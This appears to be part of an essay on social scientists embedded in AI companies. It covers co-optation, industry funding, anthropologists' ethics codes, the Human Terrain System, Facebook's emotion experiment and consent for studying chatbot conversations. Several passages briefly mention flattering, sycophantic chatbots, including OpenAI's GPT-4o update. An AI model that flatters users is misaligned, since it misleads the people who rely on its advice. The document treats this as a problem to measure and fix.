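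An earlier change at Google shows why the number of jobs is a poor measure of what happens to a team. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, a WIRED article from January 2024, describes a Responsible Innovation team of about 30 that reviewed new AI projects against the company's principles. Its founder, Jen Gennai, left her role, and Google transferred 90% of the staff to trust and safety. Apparently nobody was laid off, but only about three people remained on the original team, which could have made its reviews much easier to ignore.

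To find out whether a transferred team is still effective, someone would have to check whether it did the same kinds of reviews in the six months after the move as in the six months before. They would also have to compare how early each review began, what it recommended and whether managers accepted the advice. The staff's fears were mostly wrong if Google's former DeepMind team still tests every major Gemini model before release and can still get one delayed. But Google has sidelined the team, without dismissing anyone, if it now receives finished models a week before launch.

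### The cases nobody hears about

Almost all of these cases became public because someone famous left, an employee leaked a memo or a recording, or a company announced mass layoffs. Quieter changes are easy to miss. In 2025 Joaquin Quiñonero Candela stepped down as head of OpenAI's Preparedness team and became an intern on another team. The newsletter Obsolete reported this weeks later, after he mentioned it on LinkedIn. A less senior researcher could have done the same without any reporter noticing.

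Newspapers will report that Microsoft has closed an ethics team, but not that another company's team had an uneventful year, so the known closures can't show how likely such teams are to close. Suppose 50 companies have responsible AI teams, 10 close them within three years, and reporters find out about nine. Readers may conclude from the nine closures that these teams rarely last, although 40 of the 50 are still there. Even the true closure rate of 20% would mean little unless it were compared with how often the same companies close other small teams. A researcher could measure both rates by listing responsible AI teams and teams of similar size in design or long-term research now, then checking on all of them every year.

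The same bias can also make the problem look smaller than it is. A sociologist whose manager stops inviting her to launch reviews keeps her job, her title and her place on the company's website. If she leaves a year later under a confidentiality agreement, the only public record may be a new employer on her LinkedIn page.

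## When does working inside become co-optation?

A company can stop a critic from causing trouble by hiring her or keeping her on, and gain from her reputation while her criticism changes little. This is co-optation, and people who work inside AI developers are often accused of having been co-opted. Their accusers usually conflate four processes: lending the company a reputation, restating criticism until it suits the business, coming to share the company's assumptions, and depending on its money. These don't always occur together. A famous professor who advises a company for free, for example, may lend it a great deal of credibility without depending on its money.

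### Lending a reputation

Outsiders can't watch an AI company make decisions, so they look for indirect evidence, such as who is willing to work there. If a well-known critic joins, people who trust her may conclude that the company takes her concerns seriously. Suchman saw something similar at Xerox, where anthropology became a kind of brand.

Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, call the equivalent in research "performative collaboration", a partnership that mainly serves the company's own goals. One of their examples is Social Science One, a program through which Facebook offered data to academics after the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal. The academics waited almost two years for the data. After several papers had come out, someone discovered that the dataset was missing nearly half of the users with identified political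 preferences. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that Facebook had done this deliberately, but the company could benefit from announcing the program immediately, whatever happened to the data. Outsiders can look for a similar delay after an appointment. If a company publicizes an appointment and two years later can't name anything the person was able to do, it probably valued being associated with the person more than the work they could do.

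Carlsmith, the philosopher who joined Anthropic in November 2025 to work on Claude's constitution, tried to limit how far people would take his move as an endorsement of the company. Just before starting, he published an essay saying there was a double-digit percentage chance that companies like Anthropic will destroy humanity's future. He also wrote that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and that he would not feel obliged to defend Anthropic's conduct.

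The essay is clearly not a full endorsement, but most people who hear about the appointment won't read it. Carlsmith's frankness may also help Anthropic, because hiring someone with these views makes the company look unusually open to criticism. He showed the essay to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, though he was speaking only for himself.

### Restating criticism as a business problem

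Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd examined a subtler process in *Owning Ethics* (2019), a study of "ethics owners", the staff whom Silicon Valley companies had made responsible for ethics. Outside critics were attacking some of the industry's basic beliefs, which the study identifies as faith in merit, technical fixes and markets. The ethics owners had to respond from inside organizations that operated on those same beliefs.

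As an invented example, suppose critics complain that a chatbot encourages lonely people to depend on it. Each belief affects what the company does about this:

- **Merit:** The company believes it has hired the most capable people available, so it trusts them to judge what is good for users. Nobody asks lonely users or their families.
- **Technical fixes:** Engineers look for a feature that would solve the problem, and have the chatbot suggest a break after an hour.
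- **Markets:** Managers keep the feature only if it doesn't drive away too many subscribers, because they assume that a company can't afford to do more than the market allows.

The company ends up adding a reminder to take a break, and nobody discusses whether it should sell companionship to lonely people.

Restating a criticism becomes co-optation when the new version leaves out the critics' main point. Some restatement is needed to act on a criticism. Anthropic's researchers, for example, had to turn a worry about flattery into a sycophancy rate before they could train Claude to give franker advice about relationships. An outsider can check for co-optation by comparing the original complaint with the problem the company says it has solved.

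Two computer scientists who later worked with Suchman had this experience. One of them, Sireesh Gururaja, worked at a startup whose speech recognition software was trained on companies' earnings calls, in which most of the speakers are men. He proposed testing the software for gender bias. His manager made clear that the company would fix a problem only if the fix improved the software's score on the same skewed recordings. A fix that helped women would barely affect that score, so the company would almost never have a reason to make one.

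David Widder was a doctoral student when Microsoft Research hired him to find out why engineers weren't able to use a booklet of guidance on responsible AI. The company expected comments on things like font size, but Widder also asked engineers whether their managers supported them in following the guidance. He was told that such questions introduced bias and that he needed more training in interviewing. Leading questions can bias an interview, and this account comes only from Widder, who lost the argument. But if the engineers' managers were the obstacle, Microsoft couldn't have learned this by asking only about the booklet.

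### Coming to share the company's assumptions

Working every day with people who expect AI to transform the world may lead someone to expect it too. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) reported in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of Anthropic's staff thought AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

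These figures don't show that working at Anthropic changed anyone's mind. The company may attract people who already expect rapid progress, or its staff may know more because they use the newest models. Hiring probably plays some part. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), every candidate has a culture interview that includes a question about putting the company's mission ahead of its future share price. The question could screen out people who mainly want to get rich, but it may also favor those who already believe in the mission. Anthropic could separate these explanations by surveying employees when they arrive and every year afterward, along with people who turned down its offers.

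Outsiders can compare what someone published before joining with what they publish later. If their views move toward the company's while those of similar researchers elsewhere don't, the company may have influenced them. Carlsmith has made this fairly easy to check in his own case by writing that he was substantially more worried than the typical person at Anthropic about AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, and that he might have pushed harder for regulation. He also acknowledged that a company can become an echo chamber, but he wouldn't promise that his views would stay as far from his colleagues' as they were, since he might learn something from them.

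He was right not to promise that. A change of mind is a reason to ask what evidence caused it, and becomes suspicious only if he can't explain it. But someone inside an AI company may have good evidence that is confidential, and then outsiders can't tell whether that person has learned something or just conformed.

### Depending on the money

Salaries and shares give employees a reason to avoid harming the company. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, an Anthropic employee said they hardly ever thought about this when advocating changes that would cost the company money. Someone replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, and the employee agreed that this was a risk. As a precaution, Carlsmith planned to keep his finances in a state where he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value.

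Money can also influence people who don't work for the company. A doctoral student who hopes to work for an AI developer may choose a topic it would like, years before it pays her anything. A company that funds outside research can also change a field without changing anyone's mind, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues call "industrial selection".

Suppose 100 researchers study chatbots. Half use short experiments that rarely detect harm, and the other half follow users for years and detect it more often. Each researcher publishes two papers a year. A company then gives grants to 25 of those who run short experiments, and with the extra staff each of them publishes six. The short experiments now produce 200 papers a year, while the long studies still produce 100. Two-thirds of the papers now come from the method that rarely detects harm, although every researcher is as honest as before and the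 company hasn't needed to suppress any findings.

Something like this happened in medicine. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, drug companies funded scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective, and many of those scientists became prominent as a result. Drugs and devices also routinely look more effective in studies their manufacturers pay for than in other studies.

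The evidence about technology companies is thinner. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Meta accepted weaker statistical evidence for benefits to users' well-being than its collaborations did for effects on the 2020 election. In one election study, people who left the platform were less likely to vote for Donald Trump. The result had a p-value of 0.015, which normally counts as significant, but it rose to 0.076 after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested. This correction is good practice, because testing 20 outcomes at the usual threshold of 0.05 will produce about one false effect on average. The problem is that Meta didn't hold its well-being findings to the same standard, though the studies had different teams and purposes.

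Technology companies' funding of academics was already common by 2020, and Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compared it with the tobacco industry's. *Big Tech Is The New Big Tobacco* quotes their finding that 58% of AI ethics faculty at the universities they studied looked to big technology companies for money. That percentage doesn't show whether the money affected anyone's conclusions.

To find out, outsiders need to compare funded and unfunded research on the same subject, which requires knowing who received money. In *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, O'Connor and Callender called on philosophy journals to require authors to disclose their ties to industry. About 170 people had signed their open letter when the article appeared. In a comment, the philosopher Daniel Greco, who does contract work for an AI company, supported disclosure but asked whether journals would eventually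 refuse papers from people like him. Callender replied that the letter's only request was transparency.

*Philosophy's Alignment Problem* argues that funding can affect which questions philosophers ask and which objections they take seriously, though a sound argument stays sound whoever pays for it. Disclosure therefore matters even in philosophy, where readers can check an argument for themselves. Money isn't the only explanation for a paper that is friendly to AI, however, and another commenter, Marc Champagne, joked that many people would defend AI for free.

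### Anthropic's $200 million

In June 2026 Anthropic announced a $200 million fund for outside research on AI's economic effects, but gave few details at first. *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the fund would support research trials and evaluations of public policies the company considered promising.

Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund*, published in July 2026, lists the fund's five priorities: how employers introduce AI, how people retrain and find new work, income support for people who lose their jobs, ways to give workers a share in AI's gains, and public investment such as guaranteed jobs. Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, so the fund can support roughly 7 to 40 projects. Universities, research institutes and experienced nonprofits can apply, but individuals can't.

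Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher of science at the University of California, Irvine, objected in September in *The Risks of Taking that Sweet AI Money* (O'Connor, 2026), asking what the "funding-starved social sciences" would lose by accepting the offer. Her work with Bak-Coleman and Callender explains the danger that a company can support honest research on questions that suit it, as Coca-Cola did when it funded studies linking obesity to lack of exercise. The research may be good, but it draws attention away from the product.

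Anthropic's agenda partly fits this description. Most of its suggested projects assume that AI will disrupt the economy and study how workers and governments can adapt. None of the five priorities covers whether chatbots harm their users or whether companies should develop AI more slowly. But the comparison with Coca-Cola is too harsh, because the agenda also includes studies of taxes on corporate profits, computing power and automation, and these taxes could cost Anthropic a lot of money. It also proposes comparing AI systems that workers helped design with systems that managers imposed on them.

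The minimum grant size may restrict the research more than the list of topics does. Anthropic won't directly fund anything below $1 million, because it found many small grants hard to manage. An ethnographer who wants to spend a year with laid-off bookkeepers might need $150,000, so she can't apply unless she joins a much larger project. The fund will therefore favor large trials and pilots, even if nobody at Anthropic objects to ethnography. The announcement also doesn't name who will choose the proposals.

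The money could also harm research on other subjects. Tax Research UK's *Who will fund the economic heretics* (2026) discusses Stephen Kinsella's argument that academic attention is scarce. If economists can get money, prestige and interesting work from AI, fewer of them may study inequality, climate or health, even if no one censors those subjects.

### The case for staying inside

Carlsmith makes the best case for joining an AI company while thinking that its work is dangerous. His argument is roughly this:

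1. AI companies can do some useful things that outsiders can't do as well, such as studying the newest models, sharing credible evidence of danger and setting standards for the industry.
2. Anthropic is unusually likely to do them, and he thinks this outweighs the harm it does by adding to the race to build powerful AI.
3. Somebody will write Claude's constitution, its contents could matter a great deal, and he is well suited to the work.
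4. Even if Anthropic does more harm than good overall, his own job there could still do good.

The fourth step matters most because it means he doesn't have to defend everything Anthropic does. He knows people doing safety work he thinks is right at companies he considers worse. Anthropic (2026) makes a related argument for its internal think tank, that research on AI's effects on society needs information from inside a leading developer. Its study of its own workforce supports this, since no outsider could have combined the company's employment records with its software logs.

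One commenter thought Carlsmith's essay read like a justification for not working at Anthropic, and suggested that he campaign instead for an international treaty to restrain all the companies. Carlsmith supports such restraint, but he thinks somebody also has to use the extra time it would provide to make AI safe. He is less confident about what Anthropic would do under pressure, and warns against relying on it to act well at crippling cost to its business. This seriously weakens the case for staying, because the highest level of influence, stopping or redirecting a decision, often costs a company the most.

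Suchman, Gururaja and Widder describe a different model, working "both within and against the AI project". They studied the US Defense Department's calls for research proposals from 2007 to 2023, and argued that even calls labeled basic research drew academics into preparing for war. Gururaja, who built the tool they used to search the documents, was living on a Defense Department grant at the time, so depending on an institution's money doesn't always prevent someone from criticizing it.

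The project needed technical skill and freedom to choose the question. But all three were working from universities by then, so their example supports learning how AI works from the inside more than it supports staying at a company.

### What would have been built without them?

Both sides should have to say what the company would have built without this person. Anthropic had a constitution for Claude before Carlsmith arrived, so the right comparison is with the version the next-best candidate would have helped write. If Anthropic accepted ten of his improvements, and the other candidate would have secured eight equally good ones, his presence would account for two.

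The same reasoning applies to harm. If another respected philosopher would have taken the job, Carlsmith adds little to Anthropic's reputation by taking it. But if he excuses himself as replaceable, he can't also claim credit for all ten improvements. His critics can't blame him for everything Anthropic builds either, since the company would have built nearly all of it without him.

The answer can change when many people make the same choice. Anthropic could easily manage without any one of 50 safety researchers, but it might be a very different company without all 50. Carlsmith feels worse about a world without Anthropic, but notes that imagining one properly means asking what all its staff would be doing instead. Some might advise governments, and others might make a less cautious competitor more powerful.

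It is hard to tell whether embedded researchers caused even the best-documented change, Claude's franker advice about relationships. Users had been complaining about flattering chatbots for a year, so engineers might have tackled the problem without the researchers. It is even harder to prove that researchers prevented something. The people who know what else the company might have done usually work there, and they have reasons to believe that they or their colleagues made a difference.

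The question is easier to answer for the $200 million fund, because some applicants will be turned down. Anthropic could have reviewers score the proposals and then publish the scores. An independent researcher could then compare the applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost. If most of the rejected applicants near the cutoff did their studies with other money, Anthropic largely attached its name to research that would have happened anyway. If they dropped their studies, the fund made new research possible. If they went back to work on health or climate, the fund drew the winners away from those subjects. The comparison would be rough, because there will be 40 grants at most.

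## What do professional ethics codes demand of them?

Before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith decided for himself how much loyalty he would owe the company. American anthropologists have argued about the same question as a profession for more than a century. In 1919 Franz Boas, the most prominent of them, publicly accused four unnamed colleagues of spying for the US government in Central America while claiming to do research. The American Anthropological Association censured Boas and took no action against the spies. It later adopted a series of ethics statements, several after disputes over military work. An anthropologist at an AI developer has to work out how these statements apply inside a company.

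### Camelot and the ban on secret research

The earliest document in the American Anthropological Association's *Past AAA Statements on Ethics* is a 1948 resolution. It urged institutions that pay for research to let scientists publish without censorship, as long as publication didn't hurt the people they had studied. A sponsor that disliked the results could keep its name off them, but should let the researcher publish elsewhere. The association could not require sponsors to comply.

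Project Camelot drew attention to what researchers tell the people they study. In 1964 the US Army planned to spend up to $6 million on social scientists to study what causes insurgencies in poorer countries and how governments could prevent them. The next year Hugo Nutini, an anthropologist, approached scholars in Chile about the project without telling them that the Army was paying for it. Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist who had turned down an invitation to take part, told his Chilean colleagues about the Army's role. The Chilean press and senate were furious, and the US defense secretary canceled Camelot in July 1965, before fieldwork began. Anthropologists with no connection to the project then had to convince people abroad that they weren't spies.

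In 1967 the American Anthropological Association declared that "constraint, deception, and secrecy have no place in science." It also said that anthropologists who took government jobs without policymaking power should expect to be "committed to agency missions and policies", and should find out beforehand what their role would be and whether they could still publish. The same advice would be useful to social scientists considering a job at OpenAI or Anthropic.

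The association went much further in May 1971, a year after student activists published documents about anthropologists' part in counterinsurgency work in Thailand. Under the new principles, anthropologists' "paramount responsibility" was to the people they studied. Members were not to do secret research, make secret agreements with sponsors, or give sponsors reports "that are not also available to the general public."

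This rule was almost impossible to follow in business. On a strict reading, the students whom Xerox sent into its sales offices in the 1970s could not give managers a report unless the clerks, the public and Kodak could read it too. As more anthropologists found jobs outside universities, many wanted a code they could follow while doing research for a company. The association dropped the flat ban when it revised its principles in 1990. Critics such as Gerald Berreman, an anthropologist at Berkeley, thought it had given up a principle to suit employers.

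The rule wasn't protecting many people, because much of the profession had to break it at work. But the association had applied the same rule to a copier company's customer research and a general's intelligence report, so relaxing it for corporate research also relaxed it for military intelligence, which mattered a great deal seventeen years later.

### The Human Terrain System

In February 2007 the US Army attached the first Human Terrain System team, made up of five soldiers and civilians, to a brigade of about 3,000 in Khost province, Afghanistan. The program placed social scientists with combat units in Afghanistan and Iraq to study the local population and advise commanders. *The Human Terrain System*, Sims's 2015 history from the Army War College, traces the program partly to roadside bombs. The Army had plenty of technology for finding the bombs but knew little about the social networks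 behind them.

Anthropologists disagreed about the program from the start. The Society for Applied Anthropology, whose members often work outside universities, received a job advertisement for it that winter. As Hume and Neely (2007), in *Public and Applied Anthropology*, report, the society's board split almost evenly before voting not to distribute it. In October the executive board of the American Anthropological Association (2007) expressed its disapproval of the program, for five reasons:

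1. In a war zone, researchers can't always make clear that they are anthropologists and not soldiers.
2. Their duties to their unit may conflict with their duty not to harm the people they study.
3. People can't freely refuse to talk to someone who arrives with an army.
4. Commanders could use what the researchers learn to choose targets.
5. People around the world may come to associate all anthropologists with the US military, which would endanger other anthropologists and those they study.

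The board relied on public information and had not investigated the program, and Sims criticizes it for never contacting the Army. The board's statement also described the war as a denial of human rights. *Anthro vs. the Army* (2007), a post from the Washington think tank CNAS, took this as a sign that opposition to the Iraq War was driving the whole judgment. The remark did invite that criticism, but the first four objections would apply equally to a war that every board member supported. The board also didn't need to inspect the program to see that a villager may hesitate to turn away armed men.

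The association did not reject all military work either. It had set up a commission before the first team deployed, and the commission reported that autumn. History News Network's *Panel of anthropologists rejects idea of trying to bar scholars* quotes the commission's view that engagement is sometimes "preferable to detachment or opposition", though some kinds would violate the code.

The association then asked the commission to examine the Human Terrain System itself, and this time the members interviewed its managers and some of its social scientists. In their December 2009 report, according to Stein (2009) in *Anthropology Association Condemns Work with U.S. Counterinsurgency*, they found that military missions determined the research, no outside body reviewed it, and the researchers collected their data in a war, where people might feel coerced. Under these conditions the work could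 "no longer be considered a legitimate professional exercise of anthropology." Managers insisted that the program did not gather intelligence, but the commission replied that it belonged to an intelligence branch of the Defense Department and that its data would probably reach intelligence officers. A villager's safety could also depend on the individual researcher, because, by the commission's account as reported by Sims, how closely a team worked with those officers seemed to depend partly on the social scientist's inclination.

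The program's first manager objected that critics wanted proof that nobody could ever use its research to target a person, and that most major works of anthropology would fail this test. He was right about those works, but preparing a briefing for an officer during a campaign is different from writing a monograph that the officer might find in a library.

### Did the teams save lives?

Colonel Martin Schweitzer, who commanded the brigade with the first team, told Congress in April 2008 that the team had reduced "kinetic" operations, meaning those that use force, by 60 to 70%. Without it, he testified, "we would have lost double the lives" (Schweitzer 2008, *Statement of Colonel Martin P. Schweitzer*).

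Schweitzer's best example came from Ghazni province, where the brigade was trying to win over village elders. The team pointed out that most of the elders supported the Taliban and that the mullahs had the real power. The brigade turned to the mullahs, and Schweitzer reported 28 days without a shot. If his account is accurate, social scientists had redirected a military decision, the highest level of influence, which is very hard to document at Xerox or any AI developer. He also reported that the brigade captured 80 Afghan Taliban and 32 foreign fighters. He didn't describe how it found them, and he denied that the team helped with targeting. But it's easy to see why the association worried about what would happen to people after they talked to an anthropologist.

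No records support the figures. David Price, an anthropologist and critic of the program, filed a freedom of information request for the assessment behind the 60 to 70% figure, and the Army admitted that it had none. Sims dates this admission to February 2008, two months before the testimony. The dates are consistent if Price was asking about an earlier version of the claim, since Schweitzer had given *The New York Times* a similar figure the previous October. If so, Schweitzer repeated the number to Congress after the Army had said it couldn't support it.

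Schweitzer also testified that 72 of 86 districts now supported the Afghan government, up from 19, and attributed some of the change to the team. A team of five in a brigade of 3,000 may have made a difference, but the brigade did many other things during its 15 months there. Many commanders in other studies called their teams useful, and researchers at West Point interviewed commanders without teams for comparison. These opinions deserve some weight, but they can't replace the missing casualty figures.

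The program had serious problems of its own. Three of its social scientists, Michael Bhatia, Nicole Suveges and Paula Loyd, died between May 2008 and January 2009 as a result of attacks in Afghanistan and Iraq. CounterPunch's *The Rise and Fall of the Human Terrain System* (2015), by a longtime critic, reports that the contractor BAE Systems hired in a rush. Most of the academics it found knew little about Iraqi or Afghan culture, and very few spoke a local language. The association's disapproval may have kept better-qualified anthropologists away, though the danger would have deterred many of them anyway.

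Despite the disapproval, the program's budget rose from $20.4 million in 2006 to $135 million in 2012. The Army closed it on September 30, 2014, after spending at least $726 million. The Army's explanation was that commanders in Afghanistan no longer needed the advice, and it did not mention ethics. Vanden Brook (2015), in *Army Kills Controversial Social Science Program*, also mentions timesheet fraud and racial and sexual harassment, which his newspaper had investigated.

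A year later it was unclear whether the program had ended. Vanden Brook reported in *Army Set to Expand Program (HTS) it Claims it Killed* that the Army had misled Congress. Sims describes a successor that the Army could expand if needed, with one officer, three social scientists and two other specialists. The two accounts may differ mainly over whether to call the successor the same program.

### The code now in force

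The dispute led anthropologists to reconsider the 1971 language on secrecy, which they had given up in 1990. Members at the association's 2007 meeting voted to bring it back, although the vote was only advisory. In December 2008 Keller wrote in *The Chronicle of Higher Education* about a proposed ban on clandestine research. The association adopted a new code in November 2012, with 93% of voters in favor. Jaschik (2012) reported that it replaced a legalistic list of prohibitions with general principles.

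| | 1971 principles (as amended to 1986) | 2012 code |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting interests | The people studied "must come first" | Obligations to them are "usually primary" |
| Secret or company-owned research | Forbidden if the results can't be made public | "Raises ethical questions" to resolve under the code |
| Withholding results | No secret reports to sponsors | Don't withhold results from participants, with exceptions |
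| Enforcement | Colleagues may inquire, and the association may act within its powers | The association "does not adjudicate" complaints |

The American Anthropological Association (2012) describes its ethics principles as a way to foster discussion, guide decisions and educate. A group of experienced members answers ethical questions but doesn't judge cases. An anthropologist who breaks the code may lose colleagues' respect and perhaps a university job, but has no license to lose. In 2007 the association's board could condemn the Human Terrain System, but it had no procedure for disciplining a member who joined.

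The American Sociological Association's code, last revised in 2018, combines general principles with enforceable standards. A committee can investigate complaints against members, and the heaviest penalty is expulsion from the association. But an expelled sociologist could keep working at an AI company, which has no reason to require membership.

### Consent and the Facebook experiment

For one week in January 2012, in an experiment on 689,003 users, Facebook hid some of their friends' posts from the News Feed, which already selected which posts to show. For one group, a program gave each post with at least one positive word a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden. For another group, it did the same to posts with negative words. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in users' own posts. Those who saw fewer positive posts used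 about one fewer positive word per thousand and slightly more negative ones. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect.

Adam Kramer of Facebook published the results in 2014 with two Cornell researchers, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock. They wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they opened their accounts. This falls far short of the anthropologists' 2012 code, under which participants should at least learn the goals, methods, sponsors and likely effects of the research. Nobody could have learned these from a policy they accepted before Facebook designed the experiment, and the policy didn't mention research until four months after the experiment ended.

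The effect was tiny, but the researchers couldn't have known that beforehand. The only selection criterion they mention is using Facebook in English. They may well have hidden cheerful posts from the feeds of teenagers and people with depression.

A university would normally send such a plan to its institutional review board, a committee that checks research on people before it starts. Here no board examined whether users should have been asked, and each institution had a reason:

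- **Facebook** is a private company, so the Common Rule, the US government's policy on research with human subjects, didn't bind it.
- **Cornell's** board decided that the project fell outside its program because Facebook had conducted the experiment for internal purposes.
- **The journal** required authors to follow the Common Rule, but its editors concluded that the rule allowed researchers to use data a company had already collected.

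The editor-in-chief gave these reasons in an unusual notice, *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014), and conceded that Facebook's practices might not have been fully consistent with informed consent. Cornell's reason is the weakest, because the original paper credits all three researchers, including the two from Cornell, with designing the experiment.

Some scholars defended the Facebook experiment. *Research Ethical Norms, Guidance and the Internet* holds that Facebook manipulated and harmed participants, but cites Meyer, who found the experiment acceptable and encouraged more like it. The best argument for the experiment is that Facebook changes its feed all the time without studying the effects, and that public outrage over a published study leads companies to keep the next one private. Meta's later record makes this hard to dismiss. But the argument supports studying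 the feed, which Facebook could have done while still telling people afterward. The anthropologists' code allows researchers to obtain consent retroactively where the circumstances justify it.

AI companies run comparable experiments whenever they give a new model to some users and compare them with the rest. OpenAI's trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o update was one example. A company can call this product testing and face few of the rules that apply to research, although users experience the same thing either way. OpenAI also wants its applied scientist to run experiments on well-being, which would be even closer to what Facebook did.

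### Consent to the analysis of conversations

Reading old conversations changes nothing for the user, but they are far more private than Facebook posts. The 81,000 people Claude interviewed knew they were taking part in a study. The users whose conversations Anthropic sampled for its research on relationship advice had accepted the company's terms, but that isn't the same as agreeing to that study. The anthropologists' code normally makes an exception to its consent requirement for observing people in fully public places. A conversation with a chatbot about a failing marriage doesn't qualify, so on a plain reading the researcher needs consent.

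Asking every user for consent could badly skew the research. Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's users confide in it about self-harm, and that the company asks all users for permission to study their conversations. If 10% of the users who confide about self-harm agree and 40% of the others do, the first group will make up about 0.5% of the sample (0.2 out of 39.4). The company would underestimate the problem by three-quarters. Asking for consent respects these users' privacy, but it might also lead the company to spend less on helping them.

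The sociologists' code deals with this better. It lets researchers seek a waiver of consent if the risk is minimal and the study would be impracticable without one. An automated count of topics across a million conversations could well meet both conditions. However, the waiver must come from a review board or, if there is no board, from another authoritative body with expertise in research ethics. Approval from the sociologist's own manager isn't a waiver in any meaningful sense.

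Removing names protects users less than it might seem to. US rules don't count a study as research on human subjects if the researchers only have existing data in which they can't readily identify anyone. But if a man writes that he is the only vet in his town and is about to leave his wife, his neighbors could recognize him without his name. Privacy also conflicts with retroactive consent, because a company that has permanently separated conversations from accounts can't ask the users for permission later.

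Users also write about other people. In the earlier invented example of a family quarrel, the sister accepted no terms of service and may never have used a chatbot, yet the researchers now have an account of her character from someone who is angry with her. They can't ask her permission without revealing what the user wrote. Neither code was designed for this case, and the most a researcher can do is keep such details out of anything people read.

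### Confidentiality agreements

The 1971 principles would have ruled out most social science jobs at AI companies, because researchers there routinely give managers reports that the public can't see. Under the 2012 code, anthropologists may do company-owned research but should not keep results from participants, "especially when those results are shared with others." Suppose a researcher finds that people who talk to a chatbot late at night become lonelier, and presents this to product managers. Publication review may keep the finding from outsiders, but these users are the participants, so they have a claim to it under the code. The main exception is for participants who were fully informed and freely agreed that the results would stay private, and accepting standard terms of service would hardly meet that condition.

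The code also warns against "compartmented" research, in which the researcher doesn't know the overall purpose. For instance, a manager might ask an ethnographer to find out what makes users feel understood, without mentioning whether the company wants to comfort users or to sell more subscriptions. The ethnographer can't honestly explain the study to the people she interviews, because she doesn't know its purpose.

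The code advises anthropologists to read the contract before taking the job, find out who owns the data and who clears publications, and try to negotiate. It adds that "the employer does not have to change their position." An anthropologist who has already signed a confidentiality agreement may therefore have to choose between falling short of the code and breaking the contract, and only breaking the contract can lead to a lawsuit.

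### Harm, and whom the researcher serves

Anthropologists' first duty under the 2012 code is to do no harm, including unintended harm, and this can oblige them to abandon a project. In an AI company, as in Afghanistan, a colleague with other aims can use what a researcher learns about people, though the risk is usually less dramatic. The researcher who studied late-night users may have wanted to protect them, but a growth team could use the same finding to send those users a notification at eleven o'clock at night.

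An embedded social scientist can't guarantee that her findings won't be used against the people she studies, any more than the Human Terrain System could. She can ask beforehand who will receive the findings, and leave out details that would be useful only for exploiting people. If the growth team commissioned the study, she should probably refuse to do it.

A social scientist reading user conversations may come across someone who seems to be planning suicide. The sociologists' code expects researchers to weigh confidentiality against a clear threat to somebody's life or health. The anthropologists' code has only a general duty to avoid harm, which is less help to a researcher who must quickly decide whether to alert the safety staff.

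Under the 2012 code, participants' interests "usually" take precedence over an employer's when the two conflict. The code is firmer about interference, and forbids anthropologists to accept conditions that inappropriately change the purpose, focus or intended outcomes of their research. This rule might apply to Widder's experience at Microsoft, where he was told not to ask engineers about their managers, and to Sattizahn's account of lawyers at Meta deciding what researchers could ask. The order to delete the recording of the German family conflicts with a duty to preserve research records, although Meta argued that privacy law required such deletions. The code makes individual anthropologists responsible for resolving such conflicts, in consultation with those concerned.

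### Where the codes give no answer

These duties concern harm from the research, but most of the harm people fear from AI would come from the product. Peter McCrory's team at Anthropic could get every participant's consent and keep their data confidential while studying how Claude affects employment, and Claude could still replace the research assistant he discussed at Harvard. The assistant isn't a participant in the study, and no clause obliges an economist to stop the model's sale. A researcher can therefore follow every rule while working on something she believes is dangerous. Carlsmith had to decide whether to do such work, and the codes leave that decision to the researcher's conscience.

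The codes also offer little guidance on observations that become training data. If researchers build training scenarios from how users argued with Claude about their relationships, those users' behavior has helped shape a product that other people will use. A participant can withdraw from an ethnography before it is printed, but withdrawing from a trained model is much harder. The codes don't specify when a user loses the right to withdraw.

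Other professions have begun to revise their rules. *ESOMAR announces major update to the ICC/ESOMAR International Code* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025) describes changes to the market research industry's code to cover AI and synthetic data. In April 2026, the American Association for Public Opinion Research proposed new disclosure duties, largely because of AI, and also proposed to stop waiting five years between reviews of its code (AAPOR, 2026). *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media* calls for clearer guidelines for experiments on social media and cites the Facebook study as an example of why they are needed.

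Better rules would still not cover many of the people who do this work. Deep Ganguli and Saffron Huang don't have to join an anthropologists' or sociologists' association to study Claude's users at Anthropic, and an association's code binds at most its own members. Anthropic could write the same duties into its researchers' contracts, but the company would then decide whether its own researchers had broken them.

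## Which working arrangements give them more influence?

The terms of a social scientist's job might get her into a release meeting or stop the company from holding back her paper, which an ethics code can't do. Those terms depend largely on whom she works for and her position in the company.

The table compares five arrangements, most of which a good contract could improve. Nobody has tested them against one another, so the entries are judgments based on documented cases.

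| Arrangement | Access | Power over decisions | Freedom to publish | Job security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee in a product or model behavior team | Unreleased models, user data, daily contact with engineers | Can change training and tests, but managers can overrule her | Low | Low |
| Employee in a separate research group | User data and some unreleased models | Needs another team to act on her findings | Varies by company and subject | Low, since a separate group is easy to cut or move |
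| Academic on leave | Much the same as an employee's | Mostly advice | Company rules apply, and confidentiality outlasts the job | High, with a university post to return to |
| Outside scholar given company data | Whatever the company agrees to supply | Almost none | High if the contract rules out a veto | High, but the company can end the access |
| Independent auditor | Whatever the contract or the law provides | Great if a release needs the auditor's approval, otherwise small | The client usually sets limits | Depends on the client renewing the contract |

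People with the most power over a model tend to have the least freedom to talk about it. OpenAI's Model Behavior team could try an update before users did, but the company decided what outsiders learned about the team's doubts. Researchers at the Anthropic Institute can't retrain Claude themselves, but Anthropic promises that they will publish their findings about AI's effects and share more detailed data on how people use Claude.

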